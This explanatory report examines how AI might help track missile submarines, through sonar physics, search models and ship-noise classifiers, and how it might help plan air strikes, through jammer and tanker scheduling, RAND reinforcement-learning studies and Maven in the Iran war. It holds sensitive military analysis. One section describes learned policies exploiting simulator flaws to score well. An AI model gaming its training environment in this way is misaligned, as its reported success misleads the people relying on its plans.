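How much protection a missile submarine needs depends on where it patrols. American ones hide alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and need help mainly near port. Russia and China keep many of theirs in bastions, nearby seas defended by their own aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. Russia uses the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, among others, and China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Ships that guard a bastion and attack submarines that hunt in it cannot fight elsewhere at the same time. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in total in 2022.

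### From a sound to a trail

Detection means deciding that a sound stands out from the background. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Active sonar can find even a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can pick up a useful echo. A hunter in enemy waters therefore relies on passive sonar. A defender can use active sonar freely, and can place silent receivers far from the transmitter so that an intruder doesn't know where they are.

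Classification means working out what made the sound. Analysts have long used two kinds of plot for this. A LOFAR plot shows frequency against time, so steady tones from pumps and generators appear as lines. A DEMON plot shows the rhythm at which a propeller makes the noise rise and fall, which can reveal the propeller's speed and number of blades.

Localisation is harder because passive sonar mostly gives a direction, with little or no information about distance. A hunter can change course and compare the directions before and after, but the target moves in the meantime. Two receivers some distance apart can also cross their bearings if they can communicate.

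Trailing means staying close enough to hear the target for days or weeks without being heard. American submarines managed this against Soviet ones when the American submarines were both quieter and faster. Stefanick considers long trails with passive sonar unreliable without those advantages. Nuclear submarines can now be so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, which both carry nuclear missiles, did in the Atlantic in 2009.

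### The passive sonar equation

The passive sonar equation shows how far away a listener can detect a submarine. In decibels,

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT.

- SL, the source level, is the strength of the submarine's sound at a standard distance of one metre.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the receiver.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise from waves, animals and ships.
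- AG, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to favour sound from one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must exceed the remaining noise for a chosen chance of detection and false alarm rate.

SE is the signal excess. Detection is likely when it is above zero and unlikely when it is well below.

Suppose better processing lowers the detection threshold by 6 dB. The sonar can then detect a target despite 6 dB more transmission loss (TL). If sound spreads equally in all directions, as it roughly does near the source, TL = 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres, and the detection range grows by a factor of 10^(6/20), or about 2. If the surface and the seabed confine the sound so that it spreads only sideways, TL = 10 log₁₀ r and the range grows by a factor of 10^(6/10), or about 4. Neither calculation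 includes absorption, which turns some of the sound into heat and makes the real gain at long range smaller.

In an invented but plausible example, a source level of 120 dB, noise of 70 dB, an array gain of 15 dB and a detection threshold of 5 dB allow a transmission loss of 60 dB. If the sound spreads spherically, the detection range is 1 km, and the 6 dB gain doubles it to 2 km. In water 100 m deep, the sound might spread spherically for the first 100 m, losing 40 dB, and cylindrically after that. The range is then 10 km, and the 6 dB gain quadruples it to 40 km. Real shallow water is usually much less favourable, because the seabed absorbs and scatters sound.

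Machine learning can lower the detection threshold and perhaps improve the array gain. The submarine's designers control the source level, so they could cancel a 6 dB improvement by making the submarine 6 dB quieter. Noise and transmission loss in the sea can also vary by more than 6 dB. Stefanick cites measurements that noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 dB a decade, enough to cancel a 6 dB gain in about six years. In the deep South China Sea, noise varies by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Near Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB.

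A Chinese study that Stefanick quotes estimated how far away American passive sonars could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between Japanese islands. Broadband detection uses a submarine's overall noise, and narrowband detection uses single tones.

| Sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
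| Towed behind a ship, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Fixed on the seabed, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Fixed on the seabed, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol normally moves slowly, so the lower figures matter most. They also show why a navy would rather have a fixed array in a strait than a ship in the open sea.

### How a hunter loses contact

A submarine that escapes at 5 knots can be 120 nautical miles away after 24 hours. If nothing restricts its direction, it can be anywhere in a circle of π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square nautical miles, or about 155,000 square kilometres. An attack submarine that moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km on either side searches 4,800 square kilometres a day. It would need 32 days to cover that area, and the area quadruples by the end of the second day.

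Stefanick uses the same speed and detection range to estimate how long a whole campaign would take. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Russian patrol areas and also of the Chinese ones. Covering the area once takes about 63 days. But the missile submarines move, and some will enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a particular one is then

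P = 1 − e^(−nWVt/A),

where n is the number of hunters, W the width of the strip each one searches, V its speed, t the time and A the area. Reaching a 95 per cent chance for each submarine takes about 180 days, and even then the chance of finding all five is only 77 per cent.

The table gives the same formula's results after 60 days if a 6 dB gain from better processing doubles or quadruples the detection range.

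| Detection range | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 62% | 9% |
| 20 km | 85% | 45% |
| 40 km | 98% | 90% |

An improvement that looks modest in decibels could therefore change the outcome of a campaign. However, the model assumes that the hunters raise no false alarms, know which part of the bastion each submarine is in, and meet no resistance.

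False contacts slow the search down. If a hunter meets one every ten hours of searching and spends five hours investigating it, the campaign takes one and a half times as long as it would without them. If decoys raise the rate to four every ten hours, it takes three times as long. A good classifier cuts the time spent on each contact, which may help more than any increase it brings in detection range.

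The defender also searches for the hunters. If both sides search at random, each side's chance of detecting the other first is its detection rate divided by the sum of both rates. In Stefanick's example, two hunters share each missile submarine's patrol area and would find the submarine after 63 days on average. If the defender's sensors would detect one of the hunters after 21 days on average, the defender succeeds first three times out of four. If the same software doubles the range of both sides' sensors, these odds stay the same, but the first detection comes sooner.

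### What learned models do with ship noise

A learned classifier usually receives sound as a picture of frequency against time and processes it much as an image model processes a photograph. Nearly all the public evidence on these classifiers comes from merchant ships and other surface vessels. DeepShip, a widely used dataset, contains 47 hours of recordings from the Strait of Georgia near Vancouver, and ShipsEar has about three hours from the Atlantic coast of Spain.

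In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and trained it further on DeepShip to recognise cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. They compared it with ResNets, which are standard image-recognition networks, and then tested all the models, without further training, on passenger ships from ShipsEar.

| Model | DeepShip, 5-second clips | ShipsEar passenger ships, 5-second clips | ShipsEar passenger ships, whole recordings |
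|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet34 | 95.7% | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| ResNet50 | 92.5% | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| Adapted speech model | 99.3% | 80.3% | 96.7% |

The ResNets lost 24 to 36 percentage points on short clips when the location changed, and the speech model lost 19. These losses are an example of distribution shift. The speech model's smaller loss suggests that training on large amounts of other sound can partly make up for scarce recordings at sea.

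Both sets of scores should be treated with some caution. Huang and colleagues cut recordings of 265 vessels into more than 33,000 clips and divided the clips between training and testing, apparently without keeping each vessel's clips together. If so, the models were probably tested on ships they had been trained on, recorded in the same water. The Spanish test contained only passenger ships, so a model that labelled every ship a passenger ship would have scored 100 per cent. The speech model's 96.7 per cent comes from getting 29 of just 30 recordings right.

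*Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) gives another reason to distrust scores above 99 per cent on DeepShip. Researchers often take background noise from a different collection, so a model can learn to tell the two collections apart instead of recognising ships. The paper reports accuracies of up to 97 per cent within a single recording scenario, but its best model with fixed sound filters reached around 84 per cent on data from several scenarios.

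The shift occurs because hydrophones respond differently and because the depth, seabed and temperature of the water strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) describes a program that tries to correct for this shift during use. The program estimates how far the incoming sound differs from the training data and switches between two ways of spotting unfamiliar ship types. Of the two, the method that did better on DeepShip recordings under simulated sea conditions was less reliable when a model trained on DeepShip was tested on the Spanish recordings.

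The seasons should cause similar trouble, since warm surface water bends sound differently from cold. Published tests that isolate the effect are hard to find. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) comes close by training on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and testing on later ones. This is stricter than splitting the clips at random, but the ships change along with the date. A clean experiment would record the same ships in the same place in summer and winter.

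Larger datasets help with some of this. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) collected 4,521 hours of recordings from six Canadian listening stations, almost a hundred times as much as DeepShip. They matched the sounds to ships using the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity by radio. A model that first learned general features from these recordings and from ordinary audio reached 62.45 per cent on DeepShip. The figure is not comparable with Huang's 99 per cent, because Cao and colleagues left those features unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on them.

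A submerged missile submarine doesn't broadcast an identity that could be used to label recordings of it. A navy hunting the submarine must get close enough to record it and use other intelligence to identify it. Stefanick counted 11 Russian missile submarines, so even a complete collection of recordings would cover few vessels, and mostly their peacetime behaviour. Their crews can change speed or run different machinery in a war. A navy can record its own submarines whenever it likes, which helps it make decoys and find faults that make the submarines noisy.

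Simulation can supply more examples. *UA-Bench* (2026) explains that real recordings combine the ship's own sound with the effects of the water, so researchers cannot vary one without the other. A simulator can place the same source at another depth or in another season. However, it still needs an accurate recording of the source, and such recordings are scarce for foreign missile submarines.

Distribution shift favours the defender of a bastion. Fixed sensors can record the local background through every season, and the defender knows which of its own vessels passed and when. For this reason, Stefanick expects neural networks to help the defender somewhat more than the attacker. An attacker whose model was trained in other waters has neither the data nor the time to adapt it.

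### Magnetic fields and wakes

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion at about 1,000 m. Some developers claim that quantum magnetometers could detect it at 6 km. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, it is 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km. A machine learning model could help separate the submarine's signal from the magnetism of the aircraft and of iron-bearing rock, but at 6 km many more natural disturbances would be about as strong as the signal. Stefanick adds that a very sensitive detector would also be easy to fool with magnetic decoys. A range of 6 km is short for an ocean search but could be valuable in a strait or near a port.

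A moving submarine also leaves turbulence and underwater waves, which sometimes change the sea surface enough for a radar satellite to detect. An image model could look for these patterns among the wakes of ordinary ships. But in Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. A missile submarine on patrol is normally both slow and deep. The method may work better against an attack submarine that has to move quickly through shallow water, which would again help the defender of a bastion.

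Lasers on satellites can reach below the sea's surface but not through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time. A tracking system that loses a submarine whenever it is cloudy has to start searching for it again.

### Networks of uncrewed vehicles

A navy could afford more uncrewed underwater vehicles than crewed submarines, and could use them to carry sensors. In a search, each vehicle could listen along a planned route and use a small onboard model to report only likely submarines. Other programs would combine these reports into tracks and send vehicles to check the uncertain tracks.

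Communication limits such a network more than computing power does. A vehicle towing 32 hydrophones, each producing 16,000 16-bit samples a second, would produce about 8 million bits a second, while an acoustic link over several kilometres may carry only thousands. The vehicle therefore has to identify possible detections on board and send a short message. This loses weak signals that a central computer could have found by combining the raw sound from several vehicles. Sending more data also makes more noise, which the submarine may detect.

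When a tracking program combines reports, some false ones will happen to line up as if one submarine had caused them all, and the program will then follow a submarine that doesn't exist. Stefanick explains that a tracking program can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing resources. That threshold differs from system to system, so nobody can say in general how good the classifiers would have to be.

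Following a missile submarine across an ocean is harder still. Small vehicles lack the endurance, so one would have to hand the pursuit over to another at a place only the submarine's crew could predict. If the vehicles can communicate over 10 km, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres needs one in every 10-by-10 km square, or about 100,000 vehicles, plus those in transit or under repair. Better batteries would not reduce that number, because it depends on the communication range. Stefanick thinks even 10 km would require a sound source too loud to stay secret.

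In a bastion, the vehicles can recharge nearby, send data through cables and use active sonar, because they do not need to hide. They can also serve as decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises that its Surrogat-W, with a range of more than 1,400 km, can imitate the submarine it accompanies and lure hunters away. Whether it works as advertised is not publicly known. A simpler decoy could play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, high frequencies fade with distance, which removes some of the details a classifier could use to tell the recording from the real submarine.

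### Military programmes

The nuclear powers' own projects aim mostly at faster analysis. SIPRI (2024), a Swedish institute that studies armaments, describes several of them as of September 2024. The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, had announced a system for detecting underwater threats. They had developed it in a year and integrated it into existing uncrewed vehicles. The announcement is weak evidence of progress in tracking submarines, because "underwater threats" can include mines, which lie still and are much easier to detect than a missile submarine.

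Under their AUKUS defence agreement, Australia, Britain and the United States were studying how AI could process sonar data faster and track Chinese submarines more accurately. Faster processing matters because long recordings can overwhelm the few people trained to interpret them. France was also working on AI for underwater acoustic analysis. SIPRI cautioned that none of the military projects it listed amounted to a fully operational advanced AI capability, and it published no detection rates for them.

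China has invested in an uncrewed vehicle designed specifically to hunt submarines. It is also building a wider sensor network. *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a strategy called Transparent Ocean, with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. A smaller plan from 2017 set aside more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, for underwater surveillance of the South and East China Seas.

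In March 2026, Horowitz told a US congressional commission that China wanted to challenge American power under water but did not yet have the capacity (*Mike Horowitz Testimony*, 2026). He called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. A network close to China's coast would threaten American attack submarines before it threatened missile submarines, which patrol in the open ocean. Its most immediate effect on nuclear forces may be to protect China's own missile submarines.

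### Will the ocean become transparent?

Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, predicted in September 2025 that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". The argument is that a program could detect a submarine by combining weak clues from the same place, such as a faint sound, a magnetic disturbance and a trace on the surface. Sandboxx's *New advances in submarine detection could upend nuclear deterrence* adds vibrations in undersea cables to these clues and predicts that fleets of uncrewed vessels will collect the data. The article gives no detection ranges or false alarm rates, which are needed to judge whether combining the clues would work.

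A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that NASA had once used several kinds of sensor together over a patch of coastal water and could see everything down to the seabed, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean. As in the search for missile launchers, combining sensors also helps only if their errors are independent. A submarine that slows down and dives deeper is harder to hear and leaves a fainter wake, so acoustic sensors and wake detectors can both miss it.

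In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement, and concluded that none of the technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarine forces that are survivable now. This conclusion does not address the threat to forces that are already easy to find.

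The strongest evidence against complacency comes from the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far better than most experts believed. They describe how seabed arrays, towed arrays and intercepted naval radio signals together showed submarine hunters where to start searching. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled of the Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

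In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises the research but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". Tracking submarines in peacetime also does not prove that the United States could have sunk them all before any of them fired.

The physical conditions behind that record have changed. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare and the 1980s a period of "Acoustic Parity", as Soviet submarines became quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or China. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. In 2009, the US Navy rated China's missile submarines noisier than some Chinese sources did.

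The critics have the stronger argument about quiet submarines that can hide anywhere in an ocean. But against Britain or France, a hunter may need to find only one submarine. Under the assumptions of the search example, ten hunters would have a 62 per cent chance of finding it within 60 days in an area of 3 million square kilometres, but only a 9 per cent chance in 30 million. The example also assumes a detection range of 10 km, which is probably too long for such a quiet submarine. A noisy submarine that must leave port through a narrow, well-watched strait is much less safe, and better classifiers would increase the risk to it.

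Long and Green's history is also a reason to be careful with public evidence. The Soviet Union learned about American submarine operations partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for it, and changed its naval war plans. A navy that made a breakthrough in tracking today would have strong reason to keep it secret, because an opponent who knew of it could start developing countermeasures.

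## Planning the mission and its supporting forces

A strike plan sets out where each aircraft should be at each minute, how much fuel it should have, and what its crew should do if something goes wrong. The tanker, jamming and escort crews each fly their own part of the plan, and changing one part usually means changing the others.

### What has to fit together

Planners often work backwards from the time the weapon must arrive. The strike's route determines which radars it will pass, and so where and when jammers are needed. Jammers and escorts burn fuel while they wait, so their schedule determines how many tankers the mission needs. The tankers' safe orbits in turn limit the route.

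Refuelling alone takes careful timing. Suppose eight aircraft take fuel from one tanker in turn, for five minutes each. When the last one finishes, the first has been waiting for 35 minutes and, at 50 kg a minute, has burned 1,750 kg of its new fuel. A second tanker cuts the wait to 15 minutes and the fuel burned to 750 kg, but that tanker is then unavailable to other formations.

Communications also need planning. A radio call can reveal a formation's position, and friendly jamming can drown out friendly radios. Planners therefore assign frequencies and periods of silence. They also decide what each crew should do if it hears nothing, because a nuclear-armed aircraft cannot be ordered back if its crew cannot receive the order.

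After take-off, an aircraft may develop a fault, a missile battery may appear on the route, or the target may move. A new plan has to reach every crew, because a formation can be worse off if half its crews follow the old plan than if they all do. Tankers have been a weak point. Novelly (2026), in *Iran war ‘accelerated’ key tanker connectivity upgrades, top Air Force officials say*, reports that US Air Force leaders considered it paramount to give crews of the 1950s-era KC-135 tanker a better picture of the battle around them.

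### Two jammers and three radars

In mathematical terms, a planner looks for the plan x that maximises the expected chance of success,

Σ p(ω) S(x, ω),

where ω is one way in which the uncertain events could turn out, p(ω) is its probability, and S(x, ω) is the chance that plan x succeeds in that case. Limits on fuel, time and the number of aircraft rule out most plans.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A strike has to pass three radar sites, and the planner has two jammers.

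| Radar | Strike passes at | Chance of getting past without jamming | Chance with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | minute 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | minute 15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | minute 25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The escorts run short of fuel at minute 26, so the strike cannot be delayed. If each jammer stays with one radar, the best choice is to jam A and C, which gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.648. Jamming B and C gives 0.599, and jamming A and B gives 0.513.

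A jammer could also move during the mission. Flying from A to B or from B to C takes 12 minutes, which is too long. Flying from A to C takes 18 minutes, so a jammer that leaves A at minute 5 reaches C at minute 23, two minutes before the strike. With the other jammer at B, the two jam all three radars between them, and the chance of success rises to 0.770.

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that wind delays the moving jammer by more than two minutes. In that case C has no jammer when the strike passes, and the chance of success falls to 0.513. The expected chance is

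0.7 × 0.770 + 0.3 × 0.513 = 0.693,

which is still better than 0.648. Moving the jammer stops being worthwhile only when the chance of delay exceeds about 47 per cent.

A planner who cares most about the worst case would leave both jammers in place, because 0.648 is better than 0.513. Planning for the average makes sense for an air force that flies similar missions every day, but a government sending a single nuclear-armed aircraft might reasonably prefer the plan with the better worst case. Software can calculate the average and the worst case, but a person has to decide which to prioritize.

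### Solvers, learned policies and language models

In conventional optimisation, which military analysts call operations research, a person writes the goal and the limits as equations. A program called a solver then searches for the best plan, and for many problems it can prove that no better plan exists under those equations. If the situation changes, someone has to update the equations and run the solver again.

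Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that selects the next action based on the current situation. Once trained, the policy can respond almost at once, even to situations that nobody listed beforehand, but there is no proof that its plan is good.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, compared AI with conventional optimisation for routing aircraft through defended airspace. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) found that AI typically did worse, which did not surprise them because solvers are built for well-defined problems. AI could cope better when the environment changed, for example when an unexpected missile battery appeared. They recommended using reinforcement learning to reroute uncrewed aircraft within seconds instead of minutes. Operators would review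 the new route and use the time gained to work out a better plan by their usual methods. This advantage depends on the size of the problem. A solver could redo the three-radar example almost instantly, so a learned policy would gain nothing there.

Language models can turn orders, weather reports and airspace rules written in ordinary language into equations, write the code that runs the solver and explain the result. If a language model writes the plan directly, it may produce one that reads well but has a tanker giving away more fuel than it carries. A separate program can catch such mistakes by checking the plan against every limit, but it cannot detect that the model misread an order. For example, if the model takes a local time for Greenwich time, the plan can satisfy every equation and still schedule the strike for the wrong hour.

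### RAND's early experiment

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes RAND's earlier attempt to use reinforcement learning to plan the suppression of air defences. The researchers connected open-source deep learning software to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a standard combat simulator at the Pentagon. In highly simplified missions, a strike aircraft, helped by a jammer or a decoy, faced a surface-to-air missile system, and the program improved over many repetitions.

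The simulated aircraft learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft exploiting the effect of the jammer or decoy on the missile system. The program learned this tactic, which any human crew knows, through trial and reward. Zhang and colleagues also expected trained programs to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of aircraft and missiles.

However, training with plain reinforcement learning was inefficient and prone to learning collapse, in which an improving program suddenly gets much worse. This can happen when a few unrepresentative runs change the policy greatly. The new policy then plays badly and produces poor data for the next update, so the program may not recover.

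One of the algorithms, proximal policy optimisation, reduces this danger by limiting how much the policy gains from a big change. For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A measure how much better than expected the action turned out. Training maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a successful action 10 per cent of the time. The new policy gets credit for raising that to 12 per cent, but nothing extra for going higher in the same update. Zhang and colleagues called the algorithm a step in the right direction.

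They were also concerned about reward functions, because changing one can alter a program's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. For example, if the reward for destroying a missile battery outweighs the penalty for losing a jammer, the program may learn to sacrifice jammers. That could be acceptable if the jammer is an expendable drone, but not if it is a crewed aircraft.

Real missions cannot replace the simulator, because few have been flown against air defences and virtually all of those succeeded. A model trained on such records could predict success every time and nearly always be right, without learning anything about why missions fail. It was also unclear how much computing power training would take with dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile systems. The experiment showed that reinforcement learning can produce basic teamwork in a very small problem. It did not show that the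 method plans better than people or solvers, and RAND's later comparison suggests that it does not.

### Larger simulations and faster staffs

Later research has tackled larger fights, but much of it concerns air combat rather than the suppression of ground defences. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers teams of uncrewed fighters that engage each other from beyond visual range. Its method adds evolutionary search, which keeps the best of many program variants and modifies them further. Six years after the RAND report, the paper still lists the number of possible situations and the changing, hostile environment as significant challenges.

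Training a team of aircraft is hard partly because they all learn at the same time. A jammer may learn to support a strike aircraft that turns left, but the strike aircraft may then learn to turn right. When a mission succeeds, it is also hard to determine which aircraft contributed. Researchers often divide the problem into two levels, with one policy assigning tasks and others flying the individual aircraft. They may also train the team against a range of opponents so that it does not learn to beat just one.

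The US Air Force has been trying out AI with its battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during an operation. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund recounts that AI systems offered thousands of solutions to the problems in a recent series of experiments. No staff can compare thousands of plans. In practice the officers would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of plans.

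### Plans that fit the simulator too well

A program trained in a simulator is rewarded for whatever succeeds there, whether it relies on sound tactics or on the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a simulator checks only every ten seconds whether a radar has detected an aircraft. At 900 km/h, the aircraft flies 2.5 km between checks. A program could learn to cross a 2 km danger zone between two checks and score very well in training, but a real radar crew could detect the aircraft during the crossing.

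When a program compares many plans, even purely random errors tend to make the winning plan look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true success chance of 0.60, and the simulator's estimates have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.76 on average. With only ten plans, it would be about 0.68. The overestimate tends to grow as the program compares more plans, and this applies to the thousands of options in the Air Force experiments too.

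A conventional solver also exploits errors in its equations, but an analyst can read the equations and may notice a mistake. The reasons for a learned policy's choices are harder to inspect because they are spread over many parameters.

Engineers can make a learned plan less fragile by varying the simulator's uncertain settings, such as the radar's range or its crew's reaction time, from run to run. The program then earns a high reward only if its plan works across those settings. This helps with uncertainties the designers thought of, but if every version assumes that the enemy's batteries never share information, the program will still rely on that assumption. Testing the plan in a separately built simulator can expose some of these shared mistakes. But accurate simulators are slow, and Zhang and colleagues advised balancing speed against realism.

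Air forces can correct part of a simulator with data from exercises and conventional wars, because fuel use, refuelling times and aircraft faults are much the same whatever weapon the strike aircraft carries. Modellers must largely guess how defenders would behave if they believed a nuclear attack was coming, and more computing power does not improve the guess.

### Decision support in the war with Iran

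Decision-support software gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, an effort to find targets in drone footage. It runs on software from the company Palantir and now combines image recognition with many other kinds of data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official on the number of users in September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data.

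The gains in speed appear to be large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research finding that a 20-person targeting team in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed comparably to a cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

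The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds. If one analyst spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the review would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could complete in one eight-hour shift. That is a small number for a large military, so careful review at this pace depends partly on staffing. Planners had also probably prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war.

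On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports that O'Connor cites attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at the early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

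Planners of any air mission may learn more from a tool that passed warnings to aircraft in flight. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He said people used to take 20 to 30 minutes to move top secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit or a drone's control station. With AI tools, a team of nine converted it to a lower classification and delivered it in two to three seconds. At 900 km/h, an aircraft flies 300 km in 20 minutes but 750 m in three seconds, so a warning that used to arrive after the danger had passed could now arrive in time to change the route.

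Conley told the senators that data showed the tool had saved many aircraft, but those data are not public. Iran still shot down dozens of MQ-9 drones. It is impossible to tell how many more aircraft the United States would have lost without the tool unless those that had it are compared with similar ones that did not. Speed also leaves less time to notice mistakes, such as a false warning or a secret the software should not have passed on.

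None of this proves that AI planned the routes or scheduled the tankers. Kahn and colleagues list routing and logistics among the tasks such systems can help with, but the public accounts of the Iran war are mostly about finding targets and moving information.

### What is known about nuclear planning

Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that it is not publicly known how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Lin mentions two possible uses in planning: finding the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict, and suggesting courses of action to commanders before or during a war.

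The evidence about the supporting forces is better. American tankers, fighters and intelligence staff serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so it has very probably reached some units that would support a nuclear strike. Those units might not use it for that purpose, because nuclear plans may sit on separate networks or planners may have decided to exclude machine learning. Public sources do not show whether any country has used such tools to schedule tankers or jammers for a nuclear mission.

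Even the planners themselves would find it hard to see the boundary between conventional and nuclear planning. For example, a nuclear planner might ask the ordinary tanker staff for fuel at a certain place and time, and that staff might use an AI scheduler. The nuclear plan would then depend on the scheduler, although nobody had approved AI for nuclear planning.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

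Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may accept a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If tanker-scheduling software has been right 500 times, planners may therefore barely check its next plan.

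Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

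Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same tasks in 2022. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

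| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Summary statistics elsewhere in the paper give higher overall rates, of 14 and 23 per cent, but the cadets still changed fewer answers. In the easier rounds, civilians followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to both kinds of error, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this.

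Skill could explain part of the difference. The civilians did little better in practice than someone guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, but in the experiment that description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Even an officer who responds sensibly to claims about testing can be misled if the claims are wrong. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program, for example, greatly overstated its own accuracy.

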